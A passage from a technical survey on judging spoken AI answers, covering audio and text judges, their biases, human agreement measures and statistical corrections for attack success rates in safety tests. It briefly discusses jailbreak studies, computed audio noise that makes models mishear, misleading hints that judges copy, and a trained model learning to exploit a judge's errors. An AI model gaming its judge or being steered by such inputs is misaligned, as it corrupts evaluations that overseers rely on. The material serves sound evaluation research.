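In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that writes the descriptions automatically. Each test sentence is spoken in two contrasting voices that call for different answers. For example, a user says "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" happily or angrily. The assistant should share the happy user's enthusiasm, but sympathize with the angry user and ask what worries them. Another user praises the assistant's answers, either sincerely or sarcastically. A text model removed sentences whose words already revealed the mood, and three annotators checked the synthetic recordings.

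The judge works in three stages:

1. Yang and colleagues train classifiers for emotion, sarcasm, age and gender on recordings of the same sentences in different voices. Because the words are identical, a classifier can't use them to guess the label.
2. Whisper transcribes the user and the answer. The classifiers label the user's voice, and AudioReasoner, a speech-capable model with instructions to ignore the words, describes the tone of the answer freely.
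3. A text model, GPT-4.1, reads all of this and scores from 1 to 5 how well the answer fits, following a guideline that experts wrote.

Three experts scored answers to 200 prompts in each of the four categories. The correlations below compare scores for individual answers, unlike the figures from *MTalk-Bench*. "True labels" are the known styles of the test recordings.

| What the judge received | Average correlation with experts |
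|---|---|
| Both recordings (OpenAI's gpt-audio) | 0.618 |
| Transcripts and true labels for the user, nothing on the answer's tone | 0.757 |
| The same, plus a free description of the answer's tone | 0.776 |
| The same, plus an emotion label for the answer instead | 0.731 |
| The same, plus both | 0.743 |
| Predicted labels for the user, free description of the answer | 0.723 |

Yang and colleagues report a gain of more than 15% over the audio judge, meaning 0.158 on the correlation scale (0.776 versus 0.618). That gain depends on telling the text judge the user's true style, which the audio judge had to work out for itself. When the text judge is given predicted labels, as in any real test, the gain is 0.105. That is still a clear improvement, although the comparison includes only one audio judge.

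Most of the gain has little to do with the answer's voice. A text judge given no information about the voice already reached a correlation of 0.757, and the free description added only 0.019. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the words of an answer suit the user's tone. The description helped most with sarcastic and sincere users, where the correlation rose from 0.731 to 0.779, and it made no real difference in the gender category.

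A comparison of speech synthesisers better shows how well the judge detects tone. Four synthesisers, ranging from the expressive gpt-4o-mini-tts to the flatter YourTTS, read the same suitable answers. The experts' average scores ranged from 4.47 down to 3.97. The judge ranked the synthesisers in the same order, but its scores ranged only from 4.65 to 4.46, less than half the experts' spread. Some of the experts' half-point difference may reflect poorer sound quality rather than tone. By comparison, three speech-to-speech models that often chose unsuitable words received average scores of only 2.7 to 2.9 from the experts.

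Yang and colleagues also used a faster copy of the judge to train a speech-to-speech model, Kimi-Audio. This is a demanding test of the judge, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors during training. The trained model scored 4.38 with the automatic judge, compared with 3.96 for a version that had only learned from example answers. Ten outside listeners, who scored a smaller sample, also rated the trained model higher, but by a smaller margin (4.30 compared with 4.00).

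### Why free descriptions worked better than emotion labels

Giving the judge an emotion label for the answer lowered the correlation, with or without a free description. Yang and colleagues suggest that a suitable tone often isn't an emotion. An assistant may need to sound reassuring, apologetic or professional, and a classifier has to force each of these into a category such as happy, sad or surprised. If it labels a gentle, low voice "sad", the text judge may conclude that the assistant was miserable when it was being kind. An assistant should also rarely express anger, fear or disgust, which are half of the usual six basic emotions.

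The same problem would affect a safety test. Mockery often sounds cheerful and menace can sound calm, so a label such as "happy" or "neutral" would miss what the tester wants to find. A free description, such as "cheerful, but seems to be making fun of the user", can capture it. But a description can also be wrong in more ways than a label can, and two descriptions of the same recording are hard to compare. A tester might get more consistent results by also asking a narrow question, such as whether the voice ridicules the user.

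### Errors in the descriptions

Replacing the true labels for the user with predicted ones cut the average correlation from 0.776 to 0.723. It fell most for emotion (0.760 to 0.684) and sarcasm (0.779 to 0.703), the categories closest to tone, and less for age and gender. Training the classifiers on identical sentences helped, since the average without it was only 0.701.

Software that describes a voice can also be misled by the words. Yang and colleagues examined the audio judge's reasoning and found that it often inferred the speaker's mood from the content and ignored or invented vocal cues. A mocking refusal is a hard case because the words "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" suggest an apologetic voice, and software that relies on them will report one. The training on identical sentences should reduce this error in the classifiers, but the free descriptions of the answers came from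 AudioReasoner, which had only a reasoning procedure and an instruction to ignore the words. The tests also gave the judge a sarcasm label for the user but none for the answer. It is unknown how often the pipeline would detect a mocking assistant.

A single description of tone usually covers a whole answer, so it may omit one snigger in thirty seconds of polite speech. Tags placed at the exact word would record the snigger, but the software would have to locate it first.

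Results from newer audio judges suggest that written descriptions may not always be necessary. The rankings from the speech-based judge in *SpeechParaling-Bench* correlated with human rankings at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English, based on 416 pairs of answers. Like the *MTalk-Bench* figures, these describe rankings, and swapping two neighbours in a list of five systems is enough to lower the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) uses counterfactual audits to address the separate question of whether such a judge responds to the voice or to the words.

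### Disagreement between listeners

Correlation with human ratings means less when listeners disagree with each other, as they often do about tone. Even producing a particular tone on request is difficult. Du and colleagues rejected 42 of their first 270 recordings because the speakers, all native English speakers, hadn't expressed the intended style clearly enough. They rejected 30 of the 75 second attempts and 12 of the 33 third attempts for the same reason.

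Their two groups of listeners also disagreed about tone. Volunteers who came through a public link ranked the human-recorded answers third of eleven, based on 98 pairwise comparisons. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, ranked them joint last, based on 52. With so few comparisons, chance may explain part of the gap, but a judge that matched one group's rankings exactly would still have disagreed with the other's.

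Yang and colleagues discarded any answer on which all three experts gave different scores. This makes the remaining scores more reliable but removes the most ambiguous deliveries, so the published correlations are probably higher than a tester would get on unfiltered answers. The outside listeners tended to give higher scores than the experts, perhaps because they heard a slightly sad voice as neutral. A benchmark scored by experts may therefore penalize faults that ordinary users would barely notice.

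Human raters don't always agree, even on narrow criteria. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants in conversations with several speakers, raters marked each criterion as pass or fail and agreed with one another 79.3% of the time (kappa of 0.56). They had seen the automatic judge's written evidence, which may have raised their agreement. Most of those criteria aren't about tone, and there is little reason to expect raters to agree more often on whether a voice sounded contemptuous.

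Cultural differences probably add to the disagreement. People differ in how much warmth they expect from a stranger, so a short, businesslike refusal may sound efficient to one listener and rude to another. None of these studies compares listeners from different cultures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Scoring guidelines also contain social assumptions. In *ParaS2S*, a good answer to "Help me pick workout clothes for the gym" depends on whether the voice sounds male or female, but a tester concerned with fairness might prefer the same answer for both.

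### Jailbreak studies and tone

The jailbreak studies by Hughes, Cheng, Song, Roh, Li, Feng and their colleagues classified the words of an answer, and none scored its tone. Many of the open models they tested produce only text. *MTalk-Bench* includes safety tasks, but it places them among the tasks about words, which speakers recorded in a neutral voice.

Leaving out tone probably matters little for most standard jailbreak requests, because they typically ask for dangerous information, which is equally useful to an attacker in any tone. Tone matters more when the harm is in the conversation itself, as with harassment, threats or a cold reply to someone in distress. A model could ridicule the people making harmful requests and still have an attack success rate of zero, as long as it refused every request in the standard collection.

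## Using audio models as judges

An audio judge is a speech-capable model that listens to an answer and writes a verdict, so nobody has to describe the voice in words first. The tester can ask it to score one answer, say from 1 for contemptuous to 5 for courteous, or to pick the more courteous of two answers, such as the replies to a calm and an angry question about candle wax. In both cases, the prompt usually includes a scoring guideline and the user's request, which can be text or a recording.

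### One answer or two

Audio models judge speech more accurately when they compare two clips than when they score each one separately. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on pairs of English, Mandarin and Thai clips that people had already rated for naturalness, sound quality or pronunciation. When the judge picked the better clip of each pair, it agreed with the human ratings 65.5% to 70.5% of the time. When it scored each clip separately from 1 to 5, the clip people had rated higher got the higher score in only 46.5% to 52.8% of pairs, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. The scores were typically about 1.8 points away from the human ratings.

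This is awkward for safety testing, because calculating an attack success rate requires judging each answer on its own. A comparison can show that replies to angry callers are ruder than replies to calm ones, but not how many replies are unacceptable.

### Joining clips and adding examples

With plain instructions, GPT-4o's audio version failed on some basic listening tasks. It was right 46.0% of the time when judging whether a word was pronounced the same way in two recordings, and 46.9% when judging which of two clips was faster. It did better at telling whether two clips came from the same speaker, at 61.5%. Two people who did the same tasks scored 69.5%, 77.8% and 83.0% respectively.

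Manakul and colleagues then joined the two clips into one file with an audible signal between them. Accuracy rose to 66.0% on pronunciation, close to the human level, and to 54.2% on speaking rate, but hardly changed on the sound-quality tasks. Adding four solved examples as separate files didn't raise the average over all six tasks. Joining the examples into one file as well raised it to 66.9%, from 60.2% at the start. People averaged 76.2%. Giving the judge a correct transcript helped only with pronunciation.

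Later studies don't support joining the clips as a general rule, and the best format seems to depend on the model. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) found no substantial difference between joined and separate clips. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash picked the cleaner of two clips 98% of the time when they were joined and 85% when they were separate. OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 scored close to chance with joined clips and lower with separate ones.

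Speaking rate remained the weakest task for GPT-4o. The set-up with the best overall average reached only 55.3%, and the best of all 16 set-ups reached 63.7%, which may be partly luck. The difficulty depends on the recordings. Jeon and colleagues used pairs in which a speaker read the same sentence at deliberately different speeds, and GPT-4o's audio version scored 77.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.9%, against 91.0% for people. The clips in *Audio Judge* differed only by the natural variation in one reader's pace. Testers don't need a judge for speaking rate, since they can calculate it by dividing the number of speech sounds by the clip's length, as Manakul and colleagues did to get their correct answers.

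### Order, length and ties

An audio judge may favour a clip because of its position in the pair. When Manakul and colleagues tested GPT-4o's audio version on speaking rate, it called the second clip faster in both orders on about half of the pairs. This bias was stronger when the clips were harder to tell apart.

Park and colleagues measured this in six judges by presenting every pair in both orders. If ℓ is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same position both times, each of those pairs gives one right and one wrong answer. The overall accuracy g is therefore

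$$g = \frac{\ell}{2} + (1-\ell)\,a$$

where a is the accuracy on the remaining pairs, where the judge picked the same clip both times. The table gives ℓ and g in per cent for joined clips. In the first task, one clip was clean and the other had noise as loud as the speech. In the second, one voice was angry and the other neutral, and the angry clip was the right answer. In the third, people had rated one clip as clearly more natural.

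| Judge | Clean or noisy, ℓ / g | Angry or neutral, ℓ / g | More natural, ℓ / g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 / 98 | 17 / 92 | 42 / 69 |
| gpt-audio-1.5 | 97 / 51 | 36 / 54 | 76 / 52 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 38 / 26 | 27 / 87 | 55 / 58 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100 / 50 | 10 / 95 | 87 / 53 |
| Voxtral Small | 60 / 60 | 47 / 60 | 87 / 48 |

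The thinking version of Qwen3-Omni chose the same position every time, so its verdicts contained no information about the sound. For the ordinary version, solving the equation for the noisy clips gives a = 0.11, which means that when it chose consistently, it preferred the noisy clip in nine cases out of ten. Audio Flamingo 3 was useless on one task and excellent on another, so a judge that passes a check with noise may still fail one with emotion, or vice versa.

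Judges also rarely call a tie when two clips are equally good. Jeon and colleagues built 5,175 pairs of clips that differ in style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender, and allowed "tie" as an answer for all of these except rate. People recognised 85.3% of the true ties on style, while Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 18.0% and GPT-4o's audio version 3.8%. Suppose a model answers calm and angry callers in the same tone, and the tester always plays the reply to the angry caller second. A judge that won't call a tie and favours the second clip would then report a difference that doesn't exist.

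On the same benchmark, judges seem to be less accurate when the two clips contain different words, though ties probably explain much of the gap. On style, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% for pairs with the same words and 36.6% for pairs with different words, while people scored about 86% on both. Half of all the style pairs were ties, but few of the same-word pairs can have been, because SpeechJudge-7B, a judge that recognised under 2% of the style ties, still got 65.6% of the same-word pairs right. If none of the same-word pairs were ties, Gemini's accuracy on the different-word pairs that had a better clip works out at about 74%. That is still ten points lower than its same-word score, which matters for safety tests because their answers nearly always differ in wording.

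When people had rated two spoken answers as equally good, every judge that Manakul and colleagues tested preferred the longer one more often. Refusals are usually shorter than answers that comply, so a judge that only picks the better reply may favour compliance.

### Hints in the prompt

*ParaS2S* found that text judges work well with written labels for the voice, but wrong labels can mislead an audio judge even when it has the recording. Park and colleagues tested six models on 240 acted clips in eight emotions. Gemini 3 Flash named the right emotion 47% of the time from the audio alone. Its accuracy fell to 10% when the prompt also contained a detailed description of the clip with a wrong emotion label, presented as a classifier's output. The accuracy of gpt-audio-1.5 fell from 29% to zero. Only Audio Flamingo 3, the most accurate of the six from audio alone, kept a fair part of its accuracy,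 falling from 68% to 38%.

Four of the judges could identify a clip's language almost perfectly, and those four ignored wrong language labels. The judges seem to have copied emotion labels because they couldn't recognise emotion well enough to detect a wrong one. Relying on the label can be reasonable, since the real classifier in this study was right 80% of the time, but the judge's agreement then adds no information beyond the label itself.

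A hint's effect also depended on its position in the prompt. With a shorter prompt that gave only the audio and one wrong emotion label, gpt-audio-1.5 repeated the label 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it was in the scoring guideline.

### Rating a speaking style

The most favourable evidence for using audio models as judges comes from testing them when they are told which style to listen for. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, had four speech-to-speech models say 20 sentences in specified ways, such as whispering, sobbing or stressing one word. Four people and two audio models scored the recordings from 1 to 5 for how much of the requested style they contained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated with an individual person's at 0.640 on average, compared with 0.596 between two people's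 scores. The figure for GPT-4o's audio version was only 0.355.

Chiang and colleagues correctly conclude that Gemini agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but this doesn't make Gemini as good as a panel. Each person's rating combines a shared opinion with that person's own quirks. If all raters are equally reliable and their quirks are independent, a judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with each of them at √0.596, or 0.77. Gemini's correlation is lower, even though Chiang and colleagues combined five of its verdicts on each recording to reduce random variation.

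In a second task, each model played both parts in a conversation, and the judges rated whether the speaking style suited the roles. Agreement was much lower than in the first task, at 0.319 between Gemini and people and 0.253 between people. By the same calculation, a perfect judge would reach 0.50. GPT-4o's audio version also greatly overrated realism. It rated 96% of the role-plays by a smaller model in its family as sounding like real people talking, compared with 43% for human listeners.

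Averaging hides many such errors. On 7,800 pairs of spoken answers that differ in content, Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Audio Judge* matched the human choice of winner or tie only 56.1% of the time. Yet its ranking of the systems that produced the answers correlated with the human ranking at 0.973, because its mistakes mostly cancelled out. Its accuracy was 56.8% with the correct text and 53.1% with transcripts from a small version of Whisper, so listening directly avoided most of the loss from transcription errors and seems good enough for judging content.

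### The same words in two deliveries

A judge can also agree with people while ignoring how the speaker sounds, because the words alone often reveal the mood. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama designed the audit in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* so that the words would not give the mood away. They took 189 sentences that fit more than one emotion and had a synthesiser read each in two contrasting ways, such as angrily and sadly. They also prepared two spoken replies to each sentence, one suited to each reading. The judge heard one reading and both replies, and had to choose the reply that suited that reading.

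A judge that relied only on the words would choose the same reply for both readings, since the words and the available replies are the same for both. It would be right once and wrong once, so it would score 50%.

As a control, the judge also heard both readings together and had to match them with the replies. Miller and colleagues ran two further tests to find the cause of any failure. In the first, the judge heard a reading and chose which of two emotions it expressed. In the second, the judge received the transcript with the true emotion written out and chose a reply. They also combined the steps by giving each judge a transcript labelled with the emotion that judge had picked. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the judge was prompted to focus only on the tone of voice.

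| Judge | Both readings | One reading | Names the emotion | Chooses reply from true label | Chooses reply from its own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.0 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 96.6 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.1 | 58.7 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 60.1 | 82.0 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 92.6 | 56.1 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 46.1 | 47.9 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 64.7 |
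| Voxtral Small | 54.0 | 53.2 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.1 | 47.1 | 57.4 | 84.7 | 52.6 |

Only the Gemini models could match the two readings reliably, and even they did much worse with one reading, which is what a judge gets in a real test. Without the instruction to focus on tone, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 55.2%, barely above chance. (The 86.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is less certain than the rest of the column because it covers only about half of the items.)

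The extra evidence from hearing two readings can explain only part of the difference. Under the usual model of noisy perception, an unbiased listener who scores 65.3% with one reading would score about 71% with two. A more likely reason for the 91.0% is that the judge generally prefers one of the replies, perhaps because it is warmer, and picks it whatever it hears. That preference cancels out when the judge has to assign both replies.

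### Hearing the emotion and acting on it

GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro fail for different reasons. GPT-4o chose replies well when given the emotion as a written label, but could hardly recognize it in the recording. Gemini 3 Pro was much better at recognizing the emotion, but its verdicts often didn't reflect it. On 19% of all items, it named the emotion correctly and chose the right reply from the written label, but gave the wrong verdict on the recording. These were 26% of the items on which it passed both the naming and written-label tests. The equivalent share for DeSTA2.5-Audio was 51%.

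Guessing may partly explain some of these failures. The emotion test had two options, so a judge that scores 76.5% may recognize the emotion in only about 53% of the clips and guess the rest, getting half of those right. If it also guesses at the reply for those clips, lucky guesses could account for roughly 15 of the 26 points. The last column of the table is stronger evidence that Gemini fails to combine two skills it has. Having the model name the emotion first and then choose from text raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 9 points and the scores of the other two Gemini models in the table by 18. A tester using a Gemini judge can do the same with one extra query.

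The audit's harder task uses 1,000 conversations of about ten turns. The user asks for several things, the assistant fails at more than one, and the user starts to sound frustrated after a particular failure. The right reply deals with that failure. With one recording, every judge scored between 48% and 55%. With both recordings, Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 79.4%, but only when the prompt told it to look for the change of mood. Even with the emotion of each turn written out, no judge exceeded 70.3%, so on this task the judges have trouble with reasoning as well as hearing.

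Five people scored 88% to 92% on samples of this task, so a careful listener can do it. On the single sentences, human scores ranged from 62% to 100%. The lowest came from people who weren't native English speakers, and with 50 items each, chance could move a score by ten points or so. Gemini 3 Pro's 65.3% is near the bottom of that range. Synthetic speech doesn't seem to cause the judges' failures, since their pattern of errors hardly changed when Miller and colleagues used recordings of human actors instead.

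The audit and the study by Chiang and colleagues gave their judges different tasks, which explains most of their disagreement. Chiang's judges were told the name of a style and had to notice whether it was present. Miller's judges had to work out the user's emotion, decide what it called for, and prefer that to whatever the words suggested. Chiang's correlations also pool four models, one of which people rated far above the others (3.65, against 2.39 for the next), so part of a judge's score comes just from spotting the best model.

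In a safety test, "Is this voice mocking the user?" resembles the first task and "Does this brisk reply suit someone in tears?" resembles the second. An audio judge is probably more reliable on the first question, though neither study was designed to test mockery or threats. The newest judges in these studies are Gemini 3 and gpt-audio-1.5. Google and OpenAI have since released voice models that may do better.

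### Judges trained on speech

Instead of prompting a general model, developers can train one to judge. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *WavReward*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni on recordings of a user's request followed by a reply. GPT-4 wrote the conversations, and each request got three replies: one with suitable words and voice (score 5), one with suitable words in the wrong voice (3), and one with the wrong words (1). Five experts checked and adjusted the results. In training, the judge reasoned in writing, gave a score p, and earned a reward that shrank with its distance from the correct score g:

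$$R = 10\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p-g)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls. On new examples from the same pipeline, WavReward gave the correct score to 97.5% of conversations about emotion, compared with 58.5% for GPT-4o's audio version. When the user didn't ask for a particular tone and the model had to infer it, the figures were 74.3% and 53.6%.

The judge's accuracy on 120 real conversations was 80.8%, compared with 57.6% for GPT-4o. This test may overstate its accuracy, because the replies came from one mostly bad system (LLaMA-Omni) and one mostly good one (Kimi-Audio), so a judge could do well by recognising which system was speaking. The three-step scale is also crude for safety work, because speaking a little too fast and laughing at a crying user both count as "wrong voice".

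In *SageLM*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model to compare two spoken replies. They used about 317,000 examples on content, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and only 4,270 on the voice. They report 82.79% agreement with people on content, but that figure gives half credit when only one side calls a tie. The model's verdicts matched people's exactly about 71% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o reading Whisper's transcripts. The gap widened to 81.0% against 53.8% on replies from Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni to new questions, because Whisper had mistranscribed Kimi-Audio's fast, lively speech, which led GPT-4o to favour Qwen2.5-Omni.

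SageLM was correct 95.8% of the time when judging whether a reply used the right emotion. The wrong replies in this test used a neutral voice or an opposite emotion, such as sadness instead of happiness, which is much easier to detect than a subtler problem such as a sneer. SageLM also receives the user's request as text, so it can't tell whether a reply suits a tearful voice unless the words show that the user is crying. It agreed less with people when the two replies together lasted more than a minute.

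The two teams disagree about how to train a judge. Ji and colleagues got better results from training with rewards than from training the judge to copy correct scores. Ge and colleagues found that a judge rewarded for its verdict wrote explanations that contradicted its own score in 39 of 100 cases, and they preferred to train on written explanations. Such contradictions matter to testers who read explanations to check verdicts.

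Training for one kind of judgement doesn't carry over to others. SpeechJudge-7B was trained to compare how natural voices sound. On Jeon and colleagues' pairs, which cover style, rate, emphasis, age and gender, it averaged 33.8%, the lowest of five judges and about what guessing would give.

### Whether altered audio misleads the judge

An attacker controls the request, but the model under test produces the answer, so an audio judge hears the altered sound directly only if the tester plays it the request. The tester can avoid this by giving the judge a transcript or a clean recording of the request, unless the judge has to decide whether the answer suited the user's voice. In that case, the judge needs the altered recording and may mishear it just as the model did, and so approve a mistaken answer.

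Ordinary noise seems to do limited harm when an audio model judges the content of spoken answers. Manakul and colleagues added white noise to the answers until it was almost as powerful as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 dB). GPT-4o's audio version kept 85% to 93% of its verdicts on which answer was better, and 73% of its ties. They didn't test the effect of noise on judgments of tone, where it could change the right answer as well as the verdict.

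Computed noise is more worrying in principle, although none of these studies attacked a judge. Sadasivan and colleagues computed noise that made Qwen2-Audio mishear speech, and Ge and colleagues built one version of their judge on that same model. WavReward and the main version of SageLM use Qwen2.5-Omni, and WhisperInject targeted the smaller version of that model. Training a model to be a judge changes its weights, so existing noise might not work on the judge, but anyone who has the judge's weights could compute new noise. The noise would also only have to produce a very short verdict, perhaps a single digit.

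The risk is greatest when a developer uses the judge's scores to train a speech-to-speech model, as Ji and colleagues intend, because the model could learn to make sounds that the judge scores highly but that mean nothing to a listener.

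## Checking the judge and reporting a result

Text judges and audio judges both make mistakes, so the share of answers a judge flags can differ from the true attack success rate. To correct for these mistakes, a tester needs people to label a sample of the same kind of answers.

### The human-labelled sample

Five people rated dialogues for Ivry and Watanabe. Each labelled 60 harmless and 100 unsafe dialogues without knowing the intended labels or which turn GPT-4o had rewritten. They heard the audio and read the transcript, and were told to count unsafe content in either one.

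When a model answers in speech, the people checking the judge should listen to the recording of the answer. If they read the same transcript as the text judge, they will miss the same transcription errors, and the judge will look more accurate than it is. The checkers also shouldn't know the judge's verdict or whether the request was clean or altered.

A tester who has only one listener per answer can't tell whether listeners would disagree, and having three allows a majority vote. The tester should save the labels each listener gave before any discussion, calculate agreement from those labels, and keep the disputed answers in the sample.

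Listeners also need a definition of "unsafe". In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated answers to written requests from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful, including partial help with many caveats. For spoken requests, it helps to add labels for silence and for answers to a misheard request.

The choice of which answers people label also affects what the check can show. Labelling only the answers that a judge has flagged, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, saves work but can't show how many unsafe answers the judge missed. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) as harmful, according to the paper's counts (the percentages printed beside the counts seem to be swapped). The paper concludes that four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. This understates how well they would do on all the answers, because the sample leaves out the plain refusals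 that the first judge had passed, which are the easiest to classify.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two listeners who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two listeners agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each listener uses each label. Suppose two listeners label 100 answers. Both call 10 unsafe and 80 safe, only the first calls another 6 unsafe, and only the second calls the remaining 4 unsafe. They agree on 90 answers, so p_o = 0.90. The first uses "unsafe" 16% of the time and the second 14%, so p_e = 0.16 × 0.14 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.745, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

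Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of listeners, including when some of them skip answers. It compares disagreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is how often two labels on the same answer differ, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. In the example, D_o is 0.10. The pool has 30 "unsafe" labels and 170 "safe" ones, so D_e = 2 × (30/200) × (170/199) = 0.256, and alpha is also 0.61.

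Both measures depend on how common unsafe answers are. Ivry and Watanabe's raters matched the intended labels with an average kappa of 0.836, but 62.5% of their dialogues were unsafe. If only 5% had been unsafe, raters with the same error rates would have had a kappa of about 0.35. A kappa from a balanced sample is therefore a poor estimate of the kappa on a test in which most answers are refusals.

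Kappa also doesn't show which way the errors go. In the survey by Feng and colleagues, about 16% of answers were unsafe and the attack judge had a kappa of 0.86, which means it disagreed with people on roughly 4% of answers. The published success rates are too high if most of those disagreements were false alarms, and too low if most were misses. The team separately checked verdicts on refusals of harmless requests and got a kappa of 0.813.

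A high alpha doesn't mean that a majority vote will be right. Alpha among Ivry and Watanabe's raters was 0.849, which implies that two raters disagreed on about 7% of dialogues. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 13%, given how often each rater was wrong. The raters must often have made the same mistake on the same dialogue, and voting can't remove shared mistakes.

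### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let θ be the true rate of unsafe answers, t the judge's true-positive rate (the share of unsafe answers it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of safe answers it flags). The judge flags t of the unsafe answers and f of the rest, so the observed rate is p = tθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

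Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

Ivry and Watanabe's human raters can stand in for the judge, with a true-positive rate of 97.2% and a false-positive rate of 15.3%. If they flagged 20% of the answers in a new test, the true rate would be

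$$\frac{0.200 - 0.153}{0.972 - 0.153} = 0.057$$

or 5.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, they would correctly flag 56 of the 57 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 144 of the 943 safe ones.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, which varied between the five raters with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. An observed rate of 20% is corrected to 13.8% if the false-positive rate is one standard deviation lower (7.6%), and to a negative number if it is one standard deviation higher (23%). A negative rate can occur by chance when the true rate is near zero, or because the error rates don't apply to the test.

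Sometimes it's better to ignore the judge and label a random sample of the test answers by hand. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with their method. Their formula implies that, for the same number of human labels, a judge that is right on 95% of both safe and unsafe answers improves precision only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. Many attack success rates in this field are below 6%.

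### When the correction fails

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correction is undefined if the judge flags safe answers as often as unsafe ones, because the denominator is zero. A small gap between t and f magnifies errors. With a gap of 0.1, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The formula applies to single answers, so it can't directly correct a rate based on many tries per request, where false alarms accumulate.

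Altering the request can change the judge's error rates, which is the most serious problem for audio tests. Lee and colleagues assume that these rates are the same on the human-labelled sample and in the test, even if the share of unsafe answers differs. They consider this plausible because the judge and its prompt stay the same. But if noise obscures part of a request, the model may give a rambling answer that the judge misclassifies. Transcription errors can also differ between conditions, and an audio judge may misinterpret the altered request.

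Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can make two equally unsafe systems look different even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, each system gives unsafe answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured unsafe rate is 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge flags 90% of unsafe and 30% of safe answers from the first system, but 76% and 16% from the second.

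Correcting two models' scores with one set of judge error rates can make the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two text models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it appeared 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference close to zero, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

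A tester should therefore have people label a separate sample for each model and each condition. Fiedler prefers PPI++, which starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the gap between the judge's flag rates in the full test and in the sample. If the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the human-labelled rate. PPI++ performed best in his comparisons, though on biology it overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points.

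### Resampling whole requests

Suppose a tester records 100 requests in 20 variants each and finds that 10% of the 2,000 answers are unsafe. Treating all the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. But if the model gives unsafe answers to every variant of some requests and to no variants of the others, the test contains only 100 independent results and the standard error is 3 points. In real tests, the standard error falls somewhere between these two values.

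In Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the same problem arises with reading tests that ask many questions about one passage. On one of them, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses paraphrases of each question and deals with the overlap by resampling whole questions. The same method, a cluster bootstrap, works for audio variants:

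1. Draw 100 requests at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each request drawn, take all its answers: every voice, every try, clean and altered.
3. Calculate the clean rate, the altered rate and the difference.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping each request's clean and altered answers together usually narrows the interval, because the same requests tend to succeed in both conditions. If the tester corrects for the judge's errors, the interval also has to reflect uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to compare reviews of scientific papers, resampled whole papers 10,000 times. Each time, it also drew new error rates for the judge from the range that was plausible given the human-labelled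 sample.

The bootstrap fails if no answer is unsafe, because every resample then has an unsafe rate of zero. If 100 independent requests, with one answer to each, produce no unsafe answers, the true rate could still be about 3%.

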